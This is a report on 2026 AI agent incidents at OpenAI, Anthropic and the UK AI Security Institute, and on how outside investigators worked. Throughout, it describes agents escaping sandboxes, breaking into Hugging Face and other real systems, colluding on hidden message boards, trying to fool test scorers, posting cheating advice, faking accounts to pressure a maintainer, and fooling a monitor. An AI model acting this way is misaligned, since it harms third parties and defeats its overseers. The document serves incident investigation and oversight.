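# Independent investigation of AI agent incidents, and the case for inspectors from several countries

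## AI agent incidents and the organisations that look into them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to the user, an agent runs commands, opens web pages, installs programs and edits files, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They run very large numbers of agents to train them and measure what they can do. During 2026, some agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems, and both companies asked outside researchers to help work out why.

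Training and testing normally happen inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that execute an agent's actions and limit what those actions can reach. The sandboxes were not completely isolated, because some agents needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes reach one internal service, Artifactory, which stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet.

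A transcript records an agent's actions and their results during one run. It also includes the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers) if the developer keeps it. Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic estimated that the runs behind its own incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

An agent incident is an event in which an agent acts outside what its developer or user permitted, whether or not harm follows. In an ordinary software fault, a program carries out flawed instructions, and an engineer can in principle identify the flaw. An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody wrote an instruction for the step that caused the problem. Incidents also differ from misuse, in which a person intends the result.

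Faults, misuse and agent incidents can look alike early on, so an investigation has to establish which one occurred, and the first answer may be wrong. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July, its staff could tell that AI agents were doing the work but assumed an attacker was behind them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open which model this attacker had used and mentions a report to law enforcement. There was no such person. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated three break-ins by its Claude models as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, since a misconfigured test environment had left internet access open. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now saw misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour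 that follows from a model's dispositions and conflicts with what its developers intended. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. The open connection was a fault, but it does not explain why one model continued its attack after its own reasoning had identified the target as a real company.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

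The incident at OpenAI began with tasks that no agent could complete. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the activity to 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not reach from its sandbox. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, a package store, but failed and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a different file, wrote a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. From the next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet by getting Artifactory to send requests for them. An internal team saw some of this activity at about that time.

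On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, gained administrator rights to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Artifactory broke down under the traffic on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the company's own account, the leaders in charge of the response still did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant.

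By 8 July agents had built a new message board, this time by writing messages into folder names, and had found another route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the server workers that process its datasets. They copied limited internal data and four private code repositories, looking for anything that would help them pass ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face was the main victim, but OpenAI (2026) also listed four accounts on four other services that agents had entered with credentials exposed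 online.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert at OpenAI prompted the search that identified the agents as OpenAI's. The two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found on 20 July, and some matched. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

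The 19 July alert came from a series of attempts by agents, starting on 9 July, to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats these attempts as separate from the events leading to Hugging Face. On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and set up network entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

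Wijk and colleagues did not examine this episode. OpenAI set the period of their investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which also excluded the activity in May, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, argued in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably matters more for judging how serious the affair was. If he is right, another period needed outside investigation more than the week with the fullest public record.

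### The German wiki

Over the same months, OpenAI's agents were also writing on the public web. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, they began posting on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for software developers, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the pages as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits over roughly a week, and when the moderator's deletions started to reach their pages, they posted backup copies under names late in the alphabet. Much of the content was advice on how to cheat in the tests they were taking. The activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly in early July.

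The public heard of it on 4 September, through Reuters and a report by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. The group rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). At first the link to OpenAI was circumstantial. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about half the accounts had names referring to the company and that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to it. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September.

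Accounts differ on why OpenAI had kept silent about the wiki activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI's explanation, reported in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, is that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

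Volunteers have since looked for more cases. By 10 September, one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and nothing on most of the new sites pointed to a particular company. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the incident on the German wiki. It later admitted an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, after outsiders had reported it.

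On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six further cases. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and an event on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would presumably count as complex.

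### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside testing company, Irregular, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left that access open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

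The fourth incident was the earliest, dating from January. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the evaluator it had asked to investigate. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore uncovered an incident before the investigators began. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else of similar severity, and disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September.

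| Claude model | What the agent did | Affected parties | Conduct when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties, whom Anthropic has notified | Preliminary assessment only |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target; took credentials and user data, deleted records | That company | Recognised the company as real and continued |
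| Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for about an hour | 15 systems that installed it, one of them at a security company whose credentials the agent then used | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | That company | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

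When Anthropic re-ran the internal model from points along the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks.

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The incidents described here were discovered by a victim, by a wiki moderator and independent researchers, or by a developer that searched its files after a competitor admitted to one, and none were discovered by a public authority.

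### The organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a private American nonprofit. According to Business Standard, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, and it grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which announced the separation in September 2023. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work. It became known for measuring how long a task an agent can finish on its own, and it now also assesses companies' risks and investigates incidents. After its work at OpenAI, it signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it accepts none from AI companies.

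Redwood Research, also a private nonprofit, studies how developers can keep even misaligned AI systems under control. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, joined METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra for the investigation at OpenAI.

Three public bodies work in the same field. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests frontier models that developers give it access to. On 4 August it reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models that pose systemic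 risk to report serious incidents to the Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. Nolan found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose what had happened.

Private organisations on this list can also have formal ties to public bodies. METR, for example, has a partnership with the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency, and gives the European AI Office technical help under contract.

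### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Outsiders examine AI developers in four ways that public discussion often runs together, partly because METR itself does more than one of them.

Testing before release examines what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers do much of this themselves, with tests such as ExploitGym, and bring in companies like Irregular for the rest. They often switch off safeguards to see the model's full capability, which is how the tests themselves produced the incidents of 2026.

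A periodic risk review looks at a company's whole argument that its models are safe enough. METR (2026), for instance, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence clearly presented for the most part but objected to the reasoning in several places. This kind of reviewer judges a document the company has prepared rather than reconstructing an event.

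An audit compares a company's practice with a standard set beforehand. There are still few standards for agent incidents, and Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that companies, researchers and governments urgently need to agree on minimum ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a starting point. Its rules require outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox is closed, check that the task has a solution, and state in the prompt which systems are off limits. An auditor could check whether these precautions were in place, but the audit would not explain why Mythos 5 published a malicious package when they were not.

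An investigation after an incident works back from the event to its root cause, the condition in training, deployment or organisation without which it would not have happened. The investigator needs transcripts, training records and the recollections of staff, none of which anyone prepared for an outside reader. The company that holds this evidence also has the most to lose from its contents.

People disagree about who should investigate AI agent incidents, and under whose authority. Some think expert evaluators should investigate by agreement with the company, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Others would give the task to a national body with legal power to enter premises, demand records and question staff. A third group wants inspectors from several governments to be able to examine a developer's failures, separately or jointly, so that neither the company nor any single state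 decides alone what is revealed.

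## How an agent incident is investigated

Anyone who investigates an agent incident has to answer much the same questions, whether they are an invited evaluator, a national body or inspectors from several countries. METR set out these questions on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

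METR begins with the scope and character of the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards running, and how the agents' reasoning developed during the incident. Investigators should also find out whether an agent took steps to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They have to run experiments to answer that last question, because the record of an incident covers only what happened.

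The other group of questions is about the root cause. Investigators try to trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. They ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to get the basic facts out. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones, limited to seven questions agreed on 29 July.

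### Ranking incidents

Few incidents can get weeks of attention, so someone has to choose among them. METR had already collected 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, each involving an agent that acted against its user's intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information for the report. METR (2026) places the incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by leaving a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user or erasing traces. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that one agent in the collection produced a fake screenshot, and that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation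 tasks involved cheating.

Last summer's incidents would rank differently on these scales. Anthropic's four incidents would rank high on overreach but low on deceptiveness, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions. In July, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing invented several people, and that incident would rank high on both. Placing an incident on the scales takes judgement. The definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so investigators have to work out what the agent knew, which was the hardest part of both investigations. The count of 44 doesn't measure how often incidents happen, because it depends on how hard the companies and METR looked.

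### What each kind of evidence can show

METR asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also asks for experiments that remove part of the training data.

Transcripts show what an agent did and in what order, but investigators first have to find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed an incident because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those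 and found the four known incidents again.

The search found nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that few other Claude agents had broken into outside systems, but weaker evidence about other kinds of incident. The initial scan would have excluded an agent that faked its results without touching the internet. The review by Claude could also fail where a model had written a plausible excuse. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitors on the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the chain of thought. The UK institute had also searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

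The chain of thought is the most direct clue to an agent's reasons, but it is incomplete. The UK institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, often with no written reasoning about the cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

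Questioning the model can still be useful. Investigators cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and see how the model answers, but the wording of the question changes the answer. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company it was attacking, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The second answer may be more honest, or the pointed question may have led the model to it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read.

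Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, using a tool that turns it into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output described something real. Anthropic gives this evidence little weight by itself, because the tool's output can include invented details.

Interviews with staff cover what transcripts don't contain, such as why people ignored an alert or chose one version of a model over another. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. Anthropic now regards dropping the tasks as a mistake. An outsider with only the incident transcripts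 could not have discovered that decision. However, staff may misremember or protect their employer, and they have no special insight into why a model did something nobody told it to do.

Investigators can test explanations by restarting the model from a point in the transcript, changing one thing it sees and counting how often it repeats the act. Anthropic used this method to see whether Mythos 5 kept attacking partly because it had already started. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed. With no reminder, it never stopped. However, a restarted model may continue the bad behaviour because it is already in the transcript. Investigators also have to simulate the outside world to avoid repeating the harm, so a model that concludes it is in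 a simulation is correct during the replay, even if it was wrong during the incident.

Searching the training data can show whether a behaviour appeared during training and whether it became more common. Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for cases in which Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts because its environment was supposedly simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly in flawed tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. They became rarer as training went on, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded them. But such a search can only find behaviour that resembles the incident. The websites in those tasks really were simulated, and Anthropic could not tell how closely these milder cases were related to what the model later did on the real internet.

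Retraining comes closest to establishing a cause. In the version METR describes, researchers remove suspect data, train the model again and check whether the behaviour has gone. Anthropic published an experiment that added data instead. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more accept-failure tasks and similar alignment training. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore has a partial remedy but still hasn't identified a single root cause, because showing that extra training reduces a fault does not show what produced it. Researchers without the developer's data and computing power also cannot run the experiment themselves.

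### The UK institute's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used several of these methods to investigate an incident in its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven frontier models. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that in ten of the runs agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had also set the tasks up wrongly, leaving them without an apparent solution.

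In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts, and tried to manipulate other people's AI coding assistants. The code was spotted and rejected. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

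A week later, UK AISI still could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have believed they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on 23 October, introduced the institute's attempt to find out.

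*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. On a long task, an agent's record outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and works from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

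If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

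Järviniemi and colleagues are understandably troubled by those three runs, but the other 22 also matter. A plain prohibition stopped most of the runs, whereas giving the model facts about the victim had stopped none. Apparently, being forbidden to attack affected Mythos 5's behavior, while the harm itself had very little effect. Before the incident, the institute had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave real people alone.

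The model's arguments provide similar evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often models used each one when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the model was motivated to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

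Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has failed at a cybersecurity task and could attack an uninvolved outsider to make progress.

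| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
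| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for a model's behavior matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, so an easier target might have changed the result. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated.

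Anthropic carried out its own assessment in parallel. The two teams discussed their findings but published separately, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Both teams found that Mythos 5 was an outlier. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in between 0 and 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

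Accounts differ on why newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's simulated runs, while its successors did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and the institute says it cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

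The institute's investigators made considerable progress on METR's questions about the character of the behaviour. They could not settle the root cause because they did not know how Anthropic had trained these models, so they could only hypothesise that training had favoured completing tasks too strongly. The institute is now giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### A faulty test or a misaligned model

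The institute's incident and Anthropic's four all involved mistakes by the people who set up the tests. Anthropic's first diagnosis, in July, went no further than those mistakes. It relied on Claude's chain of thought, in which Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By 31 August Anthropic was analysing the incidents in more depth. On 9 September it withdrew the diagnosis and said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

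Anthropic changed its mind after it showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the package incident, without context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet when it had no task to complete.

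Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model took actions outside the sandbox about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. In the institute's experiment, similar statements had no effect, possibly because of where they appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had received, while the institute put its additions in a long summary. Anthropic's test with reminders suggests that Mythos 5 responds mostly to what it has just read.

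Replaying an incident with a different model but the same faulty test also helps separate the two explanations. At the same decision point, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%, so an open internet connection was not enough to produce the attack. But the test mattered too, and in some incidents it mattered more than the model. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up its impossible task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it each time. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's incident and gave the model a working way to quit, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

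These incidents therefore had more than one root cause. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But in its follow-up tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in about 59% of runs on simulated software and data engineering tasks that it could not finish inside. Isolation also won't work for agents that need the internet to do their jobs.

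Investigators can also be too quick to infer bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", points out that a bad action does not prove bad intent, and that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour in the past have mostly found harmless explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. These positions are compatible if investigators treat a bad action as grounds for an inquiry and use replays to reach a conclusion. For the UK incident, the harmless explanation would be that the agents took extreme measures because the task was impossible. That is surely part of it, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, agents sometimes took the harmful route from the start, even when they had instructions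 for solving the task as intended.

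## What METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, started work in OpenAI's San Francisco offices that evening. Greenblatt was on contract to METR. On 26 August they published a 91-page report, which The Indian Express called the most comprehensive account of the incident so far.

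### The terms

The investigators were originally scheduled to spend two days on the premises. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and Cotra told The Indian Express that they stayed until ten each night. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

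The two sides settled on these seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to the behaviour?

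The first six resemble questions that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement covered what the agents did and thought during one episode. It left out three topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.

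The investigation's scope was 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July, that of the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights to Artifactory.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had secured one exception at the outset, for describing the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. The company also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, how large the agents' budgets were and how long the transcripts ran.

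According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places marked in the text. Readers can therefore see where the important gaps are, but not what was in them. The investigators also corrected errors and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's other comments, but readers cannot see those changes.

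### The evidence

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the chain of thought intact, most of them extremely long. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could check for themselves whether the transcripts were nearly complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so the share of activity on record was a little over 90%. This is good evidence about agents that used the board, but much weaker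 evidence about any that did not, because the investigators received only transcripts connected with the board or the intrusion.

The transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from points where the real time appeared in a transcript, for example because an agent ran a command that displays the date. Where they could check the method, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but some times near the start or end of a run could be wrong by hours. The estimates are therefore more reliable for the order of events over a day than for which of two agents discovered something first.

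The most important evidence the investigators lacked was access to the main model. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run replays like those the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used to test what Mythos 5 had written about its beliefs. Any account of the OpenAI agents' motives has to be based on what they wrote and did at the time.

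The investigators also had no training data and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more datasets and several times received them. METR had asked developers for four kinds of access in such cases, and OpenAI gave it two of them, transcripts and interviews.

The investigators had six days, too little time to read 1,300 long transcripts themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them and then checked selected passages by hand. Sol had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. For example, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

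Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-sounding label. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed one.

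### What the agents were after

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in Artifactory. Within six hours, 76 agents were posting there. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

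OpenAI's own data also suggest that the impossible tasks were the starting point. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents involved broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer (the program that marks the answers) worked, in the hope of fooling it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

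To test this explanation, the investigators had Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment on 11 July. Sol found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they admit that the two motives are hard to tell apart, since another agent's record might reveal how the scorer had judged it. The percentages therefore deserve little weight. The order of events is better evidence, because the agents already had their answers before the attack, and much of the board's work in the days between went into making those answers look honestly earned.

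The agents were also better organised than the investigators had expected. One agent took over the research of the agent that had founded the board and became the chief coordinator, sending about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own task. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

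A desire to pass the test does not fully explain this behaviour, since an agent that ruined its own run had nothing to gain from what the others learned. Wijk and colleagues found many agents writing about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the models' training in teamwork might be responsible, but Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because the causes of the behaviour were out of scope.

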